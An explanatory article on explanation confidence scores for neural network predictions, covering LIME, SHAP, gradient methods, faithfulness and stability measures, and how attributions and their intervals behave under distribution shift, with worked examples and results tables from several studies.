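# Confidence Scores for Explanations of Neural Network Predictions, and Whether They Hold Under Distribution Shift

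## Explanations, confidence scores and distribution shift

A neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray image or a loan application, into a prediction through millions of small arithmetic steps. During training, a program adjusts the numbers that govern those steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with the model file can check the arithmetic, but it reveals little about why the network made a particular prediction, so engineers call such a model a black box.

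A post-hoc explanation describes why a trained model made a particular prediction, and is produced afterwards by a separate procedure called an explainer. Most explainers return a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explainer lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

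Explainers are approximate, and their output can be wrong, especially on inputs unlike the network's training data. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well each explanation fits the model and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) then demonstrated that explanations from their method are themselves uncertain. Since then many researchers have proposed explanation confidence scores, which are numbers, intervals or certificates that indicate how far a user can rely on an explanation. The hard case for all of them is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use.

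### How explainers produce attributions

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, only needs to query the network f. To explain a prediction about a text x, it makes a few thousand copies of the text, each with a random subset of words deleted. For an image, it greys out random patches. It runs the network on every copy z and gives the copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Then it fits a linear model g by minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², and uses the coefficients of g as the attributions. The user picks the width σ and the number of copies, and rerunning LIME with new random copies gives somewhat different coefficients.

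SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. For any group of features S, called a coalition, v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the feature's marginal contribution to S. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

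Take a network with two inputs that computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, and explain its output at (1, 1), which is 1. Let an absent feature take the value 0. Then:

- v(no features) = f(0, 0) = 0
- v(feature 1 only) = f(1, 0) = 0
- v(feature 2 only) = f(0, 1) = 0
- v(both) = f(1, 1) = 1

If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 2 then contributes 1. In the other order, the contributions swap. Each feature therefore contributes ½ on average, and the two averages sum to the output. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), feature 2 gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), whose survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses this function as its running example, stress that such disagreements are not errors, because each attribution compares the input with a different reference point.

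The two middle lines of the calculation may rely on inputs that never appeared in training. If the two features were always equal in the training data, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occurred, and training did not determine the network's output there. Another network, equally accurate on the same data, might output 0.6 at (1, 0), which would make its Shapley values at (1, 1) 0.8 and 0.2. Both attributions are exactly right for their own networks, and they differ only because the networks give different outputs at an input absent from the training data.

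Lundberg and Lee define the value v(S) of a coalition S of features as the model's expected output given those features. The usual shortcut is to sample the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, which routinely produces combinations that real data may lack. Computing exact Shapley values also requires evaluating 2^d coalitions for d features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but takes its weights from Shapley's theory instead of distance. Because it uses only a sample of the coalitions, its estimates have sampling error.

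Gradient methods measure the rate at which a network's output changes as each feature changes, using one backward pass through the network. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) notes. Networks are not linear, and their gradients can fail to show that a feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit for a prediction it entirely determines.

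Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ (a black image, for instance) to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 over half the path, so the attribution is ½ · 2 = 1, the full change in output. Integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Shapley values also have this property, but the two methods can give different attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values give ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Any score that grades an explanation against "the right answer" depends on that choice.

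### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually uses; some papers call it fidelity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned it into a number. Change the input by a random amount I, use the attribution φ to predict the resulting change in output, and average the squared error of that prediction:

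infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Other measures delete the top-ranked features and record how much the model's output drops. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the measure is stated.

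Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues measure it by the largest change in the explanation within a small radius of the input. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest value of this ratio among nearby inputs.

An explanation can be faithful or stable without being both, as the function min(x₁, x₂), which a small network can compute exactly, shows. At (1, 1.01) the output equals x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0), and it predicts the effect of any small enough change without error. At (1.01, 1), about 0.014 away, the output is still 1 but now equals x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The gradient is faithful at both points but changes completely between them. An explanation that assigns (½, ½) to every input is perfectly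 stable but wrong at both points, because it halves the effect of the feature that matters locally and assigns an effect to the one that has none.

Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is a constant one. They also found that averaging an explanation over a small neighbourhood can improve both stability and fidelity, if done in moderation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the network's probability for its breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation changed drastically. The explainer could be at fault, or it could be accurately describing a network whose gradients change sharply between similar inputs. A low stability score alone does not show which is the case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether a faithful explainer should smooth out such sharp changes, though someone debugging the model would want to see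 them.

### What a confidence score can be about

Whether an explanation is true of the model is a separate question from whether training data supported the model's behaviour at that input. The explanation of the network that outputs 0.6 at (1, 0) is true, but the behaviour it describes had no support in the training data. A LIME run with too few perturbed copies of the input can misdescribe a network even when the input is typical of the training data.

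Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that could tell apart artefacts of perturbing the data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explainer. This is still difficult, so a low score needs careful interpretation because any of the three could have caused it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data near an input. It differs from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data itself and remains however much data one collects. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses epistemic uncertainty as a signal, one that takes little compute, of whether an explanation will be stable and faithful. This approach relies on a correlation between epistemic uncertainty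 and the explanation's stability and faithfulness, which has to hold on the data at hand.

A confidence score may measure uncertainty about the model, the explanation's stability, its faithfulness, or only sampling noise, the variation that comes from drawing a finite number of perturbed copies of the input. Scores of this last kind are the easiest to misread. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a version of LIME that puts a 95% interval around each attribution. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the interval shrinks to zero, while a separate error term converges to the misfit between the linear explanation and the network. An attribution can therefore have a very narrow interval even when the linear explanation fits the network badly.

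Whatever a score is about, people call it reliable in three senses.

- It may rank explanations correctly, so that better ones get higher scores. This is enough for deferral, which means withholding an explanation, or sending it for closer analysis, because its score is poor.
- It may have calibration, agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: explanations scored 0.9 turn out right nine times in ten. That takes a yes-or-no test of "right", such as infidelity below some threshold.
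- If the score is an interval, it may have the stated coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value it is meant to contain.

Calibration, good ranking and coverage do not guarantee one another. If 80% of explanations pass the test, a method that scores every one of them 0.8 is calibrated but useless for deciding which to defer. A method whose scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.05 can rank explanations perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Measuring coverage also requires a true value to check the intervals against. A Shapley value has a true value once the network and the meaning of an absent feature are fixed, and it can be computed exactly for a handful of features. There is no true value for "the faithful explanation" until someone chooses a measure of faithfulness.

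*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) uses attributions to score confidence in predictions, rather than scoring confidence in the attributions themselves. The method computes an attribution Aⱼ for each feature xⱼ, then makes altered copies of the input by resetting features to a baseline, choosing each feature with probability proportional to |Aⱼ/xⱼ|. The confidence score is the share of copies on which the network keeps its original label. On a network for handwritten digits, 70% of ordinary digit images scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of notMNIST images.

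That is useful evidence about whether to trust a prediction. However, the procedure does not check the attributions, and the results depended on them. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar images was widest with a SHAP variant and narrowest with plain gradients. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) examines another related task, attributing a model's uncertainty to its input features. Those attributions are also explanations, and they could have their own confidence scores.

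### Kinds of distribution shift

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't, but the boundary is not always clear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions its designers planned for, while a rare European sign is within them but may still be unfamiliar to the model because it appears in only a few training images.

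Most of the examples below come from their review.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs; the rule linking input to correct label stays the same | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Concept shift | The rule; the inputs stay the same | Doctors lower the threshold for a diagnosis |
| Corruption | The measurement of the input | A camera blurs; software mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit |
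| New classes | The set of possible labels | A sign appears that no training image showed |
| Drift | Any of these, gradually | A sensor mounting wears and vibration grows |

Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. Hodge and colleagues count corruption as a form of covariate shift and new classes as semantic shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also counts new classes as semantic shift, and it separates near shift from far shift by the size of the change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds prior-probability shift, in which labels become more or less common while each class looks the same as before, as when flu becomes more common in winter.

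These shifts affect explanation scores differently. Under pure concept shift, the network and its input distribution stay the same, so explanations remain as faithful as before and their scores do not change, even though the predictions are wrong more often. Detecting this increase in errors requires fresh labels, because a score computed from the input and the network alone cannot reflect it.

Calibration and coverage are averages over a particular mix of inputs, so they can change when the mix does. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true value for every familiar input and for half of the unfamiliar ones. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar in testing, measured coverage is 95%. If half are unfamiliar in use, coverage falls to 75%, even though the network, the explainer and the procedure for building the intervals are unchanged.

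## How explanations go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar data can make an explanation misleading in two ways. The input itself may be out-of-distribution, like an X-ray from a hospital whose patients and machines differ from those in the training data. Or the input may resemble the training data, but the altered copies that the explainer makes of it may not. LIME and SHAP compute attributions from the network's outputs on such copies, so their explanations can be misleading even for an image from the training set.

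Both problems can occur at once, because hiding parts of an unfamiliar image makes it even more unfamiliar. The distinction still matters, because a repair or confidence score that handles one problem may not help with the other.

### When the input is unfamiliar

Early work dealt with explanations fitted once and then reused. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, studied simple models that imitate a network across a whole dataset, and measured fidelity as the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. In their example, two features x₁ and x₂ always move together in the training data. The network answers "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, while the explanation predicts "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation has perfect fidelity on the training data but uses the wrong feature. If the two features later vary independently, each as likely to be positive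 as negative, the explanation and the network agree only half the time.

Their method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), fits the explanation for the worst case over a bounded set of shifts. For each training input x, it searches for the small change δ at which the explanation E and the network B disagree most, and then adjusts E to reduce that disagreement:

minimize over E: average over x of max ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)), with δ in Δ

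Here ℓ measures disagreement, and the set Δ limits both the change to any one feature and the total change across features. In the example, changing x₁ alone exposes the error because E's output changes and B's does not.

Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explanations on data from one US state, school district or county and checked them on another. The fidelity of LIME and SHAP fell by 12–19%, and that of ROPE by 0–7%. But a small drop doesn't always mean higher fidelity after the shift. On bail records, a single ROPE logistic regression fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, while LIME still scored 0.64 after the shift. A version of ROPE with a separate set of rules for each cluster of inputs scored higher, at 0.82 before the shift and 0.77 after. ROPE's protection also covers only shifts inside Δ, which someone has to choose before knowing how the data will change.

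That test reused a handful of LIME and SHAP explanations for all inputs, whereas people normally compute a new explanation for each one. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) tested new explanations for each input in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* They used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, training networks on three locations and testing them on the fourth. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a late layer of an image network and sums them into a heatmap. On photographs from the unseen location, networks that named the animal correctly still produced heatmaps that highlighted tree branches.

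To measure this, they started from a blurred copy of each photograph, restored its pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and recorded the network's score for the class as it recovered. The insertion score is the area under the curve of class score against the fraction of pixels restored, and it is high when the top-ranked pixels restore the class score early.

| Training method | Insertion score, familiar locations | Insertion score, unseen location |
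|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO (minimizes error on the worst-off group of training data) | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| IRM (seeks features that predict the label equally well in every group) | 0.612 | 0.520 |

Networks trained the ordinary way lost a quarter of their score. GroupDRO and IRM are training methods meant to help networks cope with unseen data, but GroupDRO ended barely ahead of ordinary training and IRM ended behind it. Li and colleagues also used map data to predict how urban each patch of land would be, leaving out one continental region at a time. They compared the attributions with those of a model that domain experts had checked. The average similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.535 to −0.113.

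These results show that something degrades, but it is less clear whether it is the explanation method or the network. A heatmap that highlights branches may be faithful to a network that really uses branches, since each camera photographs the same background repeatedly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Rethinking Robustness*, arguing that tests of attribution stability largely ignore changes in the network's output and so can expose a weakness of the network instead of the attribution method. The averages also combine photographs that the network classified correctly with those it got wrong, and the network with ordinary training got only 46.1% right at unseen locations. The most striking claim, that explanations drift while predictions stay correct, therefore rests mainly on example images.

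Li and colleagues' repair, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), changes how the network trains. It works as follows:

1. Take two training images with the same label from different sources, such as two photographs of coyotes from different cameras, and blend them pixel by pixel.
2. Compute a heatmap for each original image, and blend the two heatmaps in the same proportion.
3. Compute a heatmap for the blended image, and penalize the network for any difference between it and the blended heatmap.
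4. Add a penalty on the total size of the heatmaps, because a network could otherwise satisfy step 3 by spreading importance evenly over every pixel.

On unseen camera locations, DRE raised the insertion score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The insertion gain recovered roughly 30% of what ordinary training lost. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the gains were smaller, with insertion rising from 0.819 to 0.840 and accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%. The method requires training data from several sources and control over training, so someone who has only a trained network cannot use it.

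One of their side experiments matters for confidence scores because it shows that more consistent explanations can be worse, as the constant explanation in the previous section suggested. When they removed the consistency penalty of step 3 and kept only the size penalty, the network's heatmaps became more consistent across sources than under the full method, with an error of 0.364 against 0.773. But insertion fell from 0.772 to 0.698 and accuracy from 80.2% to 71.2%.

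*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports a newer test of subset-selection explainers, which divide an image into regions and add them to the explanation one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves an objective. The researchers paired CUB, a set of bird photographs, with three shifted sets. Besides insertion, they measured deletion, which removes the top-ranked regions first and records the area under the falling curve, so lower is better.

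| Image set | Insertion, existing method | Insertion, with their repair | Deletion, existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds (familiar) | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 |
| Other North American birds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 |
| Photographs of non-animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 |
| CUB birds with noise and distortions | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 |

Insertion fell by 28% on the other birds, 57% on the non-animals and 49% on the distorted images. Deletion did not get worse, and on two of the three shifted sets it improved by more than a third. This is probably because both measures add up the probability the network gives to its predicted class. If the network is less sure of an unfamiliar image, both measures fall, regardless of the explanation's quality. Lower confidence therefore probably explains some of the drop in insertion that Gupta and colleagues found. It is less likely to explain the result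 from Li and colleagues, who scaled the network's score to 1 before comparing.

The repair replaces one term of the selection objective with an estimate of uncertainty. To compute this estimate, the procedure adds random noise to the network's weights, with more noise for inputs farther from the average training image, and measures the size of the gradients at each layer. It repeats this several times, averages the results, and computes how far the averages are from typical values for training images. A larger distance means higher uncertainty, and the explainer tends to select regions with low uncertainty.

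The repair recovered only about 16% of the lost insertion score on the other birds, 9% on the non-animals, and 3% on the distorted images. For object detection, it raised insertion in every setting but made deletion worse in most of them. The last step of the uncertainty estimate rescales the distances within each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Even if every item in a batch were far from the training data, one of them would receive full confidence. The estimate is therefore enough for choosing between regions, but a user can't judge from it whether to trust the finished explanation.

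Both studies test whether explanations get worse, but in a hospital it matters more whether a bad explanation is a sign of a bad prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both on held-out NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, about 42,000 of them on X-rays from the new hospitals. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

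They scored each heatmap by its enrichment: the share of attribution that falls on the chest region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A value of 1 means that the heatmap is spread evenly. They then checked how often a correct flag outscored a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance, and compared enrichment with the decision margin, which is simply how far the network's output lies from its threshold. For the convolutional network the results were:

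| Hospital | Enrichment of the heatmap | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (familiar) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Unlike the heatmaps for the wildlife photographs, the convolutional network's heatmaps stayed on the chest at every hospital, with median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67. At Stanford, they became less concentrated for five of six diseases, whereas the transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated overall. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the disease and the network.

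Chapagai and colleagues also fitted a detector at NIH that combined enrichment with the network's own confidence. More concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong there, so enrichment received a small negative weight. The relation was reversed in Hanoi, where adding enrichment made the detector worse by 0.023. Across both networks and all sites, the data rule out a gain above 0.011. Refitting the detector with local labels did not improve the detection of wrong flags either.

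This is the strongest evidence available on natural shift, and it counts heavily against using a heatmap's appearance to detect errors. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, because enrichment measures whether a heatmap falls where a doctor would expect, and a faithful heatmap of a network that relies on the wrong features can fall anywhere. There is also a mathematical reason to expect heatmaps to detect errors poorly in networks that end by averaging their feature maps, as DenseNet does. The class activation map adds up the same quantities as the class score, only without averaging over the image, so it contains no independent evidence about the decision.

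Some explainers need their own training data, so distribution shift can cause errors in the explainer as well as in the network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a dictionary of directions that reconstruct a network's internal activations. According to *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), unfamiliar inputs change which directions the network uses, so the dictionary fits the activations less well. Concept explanations, which describe a prediction in terms such as "striped", have a similar weakness. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports larger errors as the images that define the concepts differ more from the network's own data.

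### When only the explainer's copies are unfamiliar

Suppose a brain scan has two patches, one with a tumour and one without, and a network gives it a 0.95 probability of "tumour". Blacking out the healthy patch should not change the output, but it falls to 0.30 because the network was not trained on half-black scans. The output is 0.20 with the tumour patch blacked out and 0.10 with both blacked out. The Shapley value of the tumour patch is the average of 0.30 − 0.10 and 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.475. The value of the healthy patch is the average of 0.20 − 0.10 and 0.95 − 0.30, or 0.375. The two values are close because blacking out the healthy patch also lowers the output. If the output had stayed at 0.95 with only the healthy patch hidden, and had been 0.10 whenever the tumour was hidden, the values would have been 0.85 for the tumour patch and 0 for the healthy patch.

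The numbers above are invented, but real networks do fail this way. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that switches from "tumour" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of a scan are hidden and the tumour is left in view. The paper calls this missingness bias, and measures it by how far the mix of predicted classes on masked inputs departs from the mix on whole ones. The measure is imperfect because hiding an actual tumour should change some predictions to "healthy" even without this bias.

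Sarpong and Commey describe a network's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation". The principled fix is to fill the gaps with realistic content from a generative model, so that the copies resemble real data, but then someone has to verify the generative model too.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, take an approach that requires less computation. They correct the network's probabilities on the masked copies without changing the copies themselves. They start from the premise that a network can be well calibrated on whole images but poorly calibrated on masked ones. If it gives its predictions on masked images a probability of 0.9 but is right only half the time, that overconfidence carries over into every attribution that uses those outputs.

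They prove how this affects global explanations, which rank features by their value to the network over a whole dataset. Define the predictive power v(S) of a set of features S as the reduction in the network's average loss when it sees S, compared with seeing nothing. For the standard cross-entropy loss, it splits into three parts:

v(S) = (baseline bias) + I(f_S ; Y) − CE(f_S)

The baseline bias measures how far the network's output on a fully masked input is from the true class frequencies, so it is the same for every S. The mutual information I(f_S ; Y) measures how much information the network's output gives about the true label Y when only S is visible, which is what a user wants to know. CE(f_S) is the calibration error on inputs with only S visible.

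Suppose two features each carry 0.30 units of information about the label, but the network's calibration error is 0.05 when only the first is visible and 0.20 when only the second is. The first feature then has 0.15 more predictive power and ranks higher, although the two are equally informative. They would rank equally if the network were perfectly calibrated under every mask.

For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues prove a bound. Let φ be the attribution, φ* the attribution that a perfectly calibrated network would have received, d the number of features, and CE_max the largest calibration error over all masks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

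(1/d)·‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8·log(1/δ))

This bound gives a reason to reduce calibration error under all masks, not just on whole inputs, but it is too loose to limit the error in the explanation, even with perfect calibration. At 95% confidence, its last term is about 4.9 and does not shrink as calibration improves. The left side can never exceed 4, because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. The case for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

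Their method, ReCalX, rests on temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With scores of 4 and 0, the network's probability for the first class is 0.98. With T = 4 the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each degree of masking:

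1. Take a few hundred labelled validation examples. The main experiments used 200.
2. Divide the range of possible masking, from none to all features hidden, into equal bins. Beyond ten bins the improvement is small.
3. For each bin, make masked copies of the examples (ten per example) and choose the temperature that minimizes the network's cross-entropy loss on them against the true labels.
4. When explaining a new input, look up the temperature for each copy according to how much of it is hidden, rescale the output, and hand the result to LIME or SHAP as usual.

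The scaling loses no information about the label, because anyone who knows the temperature can undo it. Decker and colleagues want this property so that the explanation still describes the original network. The table gives the largest calibration error across masking levels for four image networks on ImageNet, with black as the masking colour.

| Network | No correction | One temperature, fitted on whole images | ReCalX |
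|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Calibrating on whole images (middle column) made the vision transformer worse on masked ones, and the same happened in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset reported for tabular data. ReCalX reduced the largest error in every case, though by only 7% on one tabular network. Errors mostly grow as more of the input is masked, but ResNet50 is worst when little is masked.

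Decker and colleagues tested whether better calibration also improves explanations. They removed the features that Shapley values ranked highest, retrained the network without them, and measured the increase in loss. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the top three features as ranked by the original explanations raised the loss by 24%. Removing the top three as ranked by ReCalX raised it by 33%, so ReCalX had identified more important features. This is good evidence, because the retrained network no longer faces inputs unlike its training data. ReCalX also made explanations of images more stable. For Kernel SHAP on ResNet50, the largest change in the explanation under tiny alterations of the input fell from 2.87 to 2.14.

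Temperature scaling never changes the top class. In the brain scan example, a network that switches to "healthy" when the wrong patch disappears will still answer "healthy" after ReCalX, only with less confidence. MCal, the correction by Sridhar and colleagues, can change the top class. It multiplies the raw scores z by a matrix and adds an offset, R(z) = Wz + b, with W and b fitted so that the output on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the whole input. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often matched or outperformed retraining the network on masked inputs. However, the explanation then describes a network whose answers on masked inputs may differ from the original's.

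### What each route requires of a confidence score

To be useful on unfamiliar inputs, a score has to keep its meaning on data that nobody used to tune it. The Hanoi result shows the risk, because a signal that pointed slightly one way at the training hospital pointed the other way abroad. Passing tests on familiar data, or on one shifted dataset, doesn't show that a score meets this requirement. Consistency between explanations is not enough either, given what happened to Li and colleagues' network when only the size penalty remained. Inlier scores are more relevant because they measure how closely an input resembles the training data, but they can't establish whether the explanation is faithful, since an unusual photograph can have an accurate heatmap.

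A score based only on the input fails when the copies are unfamiliar. The brain scan is an ordinary scan, so its inlier score would be high even though the attributions were badly off. The score has to take account of the copies, either by how far they lie from the training data or by how well calibrated the network's probabilities are at each level of masking. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that the second option is limited because calibration is a property of groups, so it can be used to evaluate a network and a masking method together but not a single explanation.

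Repeating the explanation does not help with this problem. The Shapley values in the brain scan example are exact, so every run returns 0.475 and 0.375, and an interval built from repeated runs would have zero width. A good insertion or deletion score is not much reassurance either, because those tests show the network partly hidden images of the same kind.

Even a careful correction may fail when the two problems occur together. Decker and colleagues fitted their temperatures and tested them on different samples from the same datasets, so their results don't show whether temperatures fitted at one hospital would work at another. Refitting would take only a few hundred labelled examples from the new site, but they would have to be labelled before anyone could rely on the explanations there.

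## Intervals from repeating the explanation

A simple way to judge an explanation is to repeat it and look at the spread, but what the spread reflects depends on what changes between repetitions. If the explainer draws new perturbed copies of the input and queries the same network, the spread reflects sampling noise. If the network is retrained and the new one explained, the spread reflects uncertainty about the model. On an unfamiliar input, the sampling noise can be tiny while the uncertainty about the model is large.

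### Redrawing the copies

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the methods of Slack and colleagues, estimate sampling noise from a single run by treating LIME's regression as a statistical estimate. Write each of the N copies z as a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, and keep π(z) for its weight and f(z) for the network's output on it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Assume that each output is a linear function of the features plus an error, f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z). Copies close to the original have a smaller error variance, so the linear function has to fit them more closely.
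2. Choose prior distributions for φ and σ². The prior for φ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and the prior for σ² is weak enough to have almost no influence.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. The estimate of φ is φ̂ = V·Zᵀ·Π·Y, with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹. The rows of Z are the copies, Π has the weights on its diagonal, Y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix.
4. Measure the misfit, s² = (1/N)·[Σ π(z)·(f(z) − φ̂·z)² + |φ̂|²].
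5. Report the 95% interval for feature i, which is φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96·s·√Vᵢᵢ once N reaches about a hundred.

The centre φ̂ is the attribution that LIME or Kernel SHAP gives for the same copies and weights, so the method adds an interval without changing the explanation. BayesSHAP differs from BayesLIME only in taking its weights from Shapley's theory.

The same formulas predict how many copies an explanation needs. If each feature is present with probability ½, about half of the copies contain feature i, and a quarter contain both i and any given other feature. The entries of ZᵀΠZ are then about π̄N/2 on the diagonal and π̄N/4 elsewhere, where π̄ is the average weight. Inverting the matrix gives Vᵢᵢ ≈ 4/(π̄N) when there are more than a few features. The distance W from the centre of the interval to either end is therefore about 1.96·2s/√(π̄N). Solving for N, and subtracting the S copies already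 drawn, gives the number still to draw:

G = 4s² / (π̄·(W/1.96)²) − S

Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, though their formula makes it half the width. Suppose a first batch of 200 copies gives s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.5. An interval of ±0.02 needs 1,337 more copies and an interval of ±0.01 needs 5,947 more, because halving the width quadruples the total number of copies needed. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the predicted widths closely matched the observed ones. The number of copies needed for the tighter intervals ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed number is too large for some images and too small for others.

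Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the attribution from 10,000 copies.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit (loan applications) | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |

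BayesLIME's intervals contain the target value about as often as they should, except on some photographs, while BayesSHAP's intervals are often too narrow. The target value is only what the same explainer produces with more perturbed copies of the input, so it may still describe the network poorly.

Slack and colleagues measure that misfit with the error term ε. They score an explanation by the probability density of ε at zero, which is about 0.4/s when there are many copies. A misfit of s = 0.1 gives a density of 4, and s = 0.2 gives 2. Because the score is a density and not a probability, it can be used to rank explanations but can't be used to conclude that one is 90% likely to be right. In a small study, 31 people tried to recognize digits after the researchers hid the features that an explanation ranked highest. They failed on 30.7% of the images when the researchers picked the explanation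 by this density, and on 25.7% when they picked a LIME explanation by its ordinary fidelity measure. Hiding the features that matter more should cause more failures, so the density picked somewhat better explanations, although the test used only 15 images.

The interval and the density depend only on the copies and the network's outputs, not on the training data. Suppose a network with one input x is trained on values between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 3 at x = 2. An explainer draws 1,000 copies around x = 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network's outputs deviate from a straight line by about 0.1. The standard error of the slope is 0.1/(0.5·√1000), or about 0.006, and the 95% interval is 3 ± 0.012. The explainer has measured the slope precisely, even though the training data did not determine the slope at x = 2.

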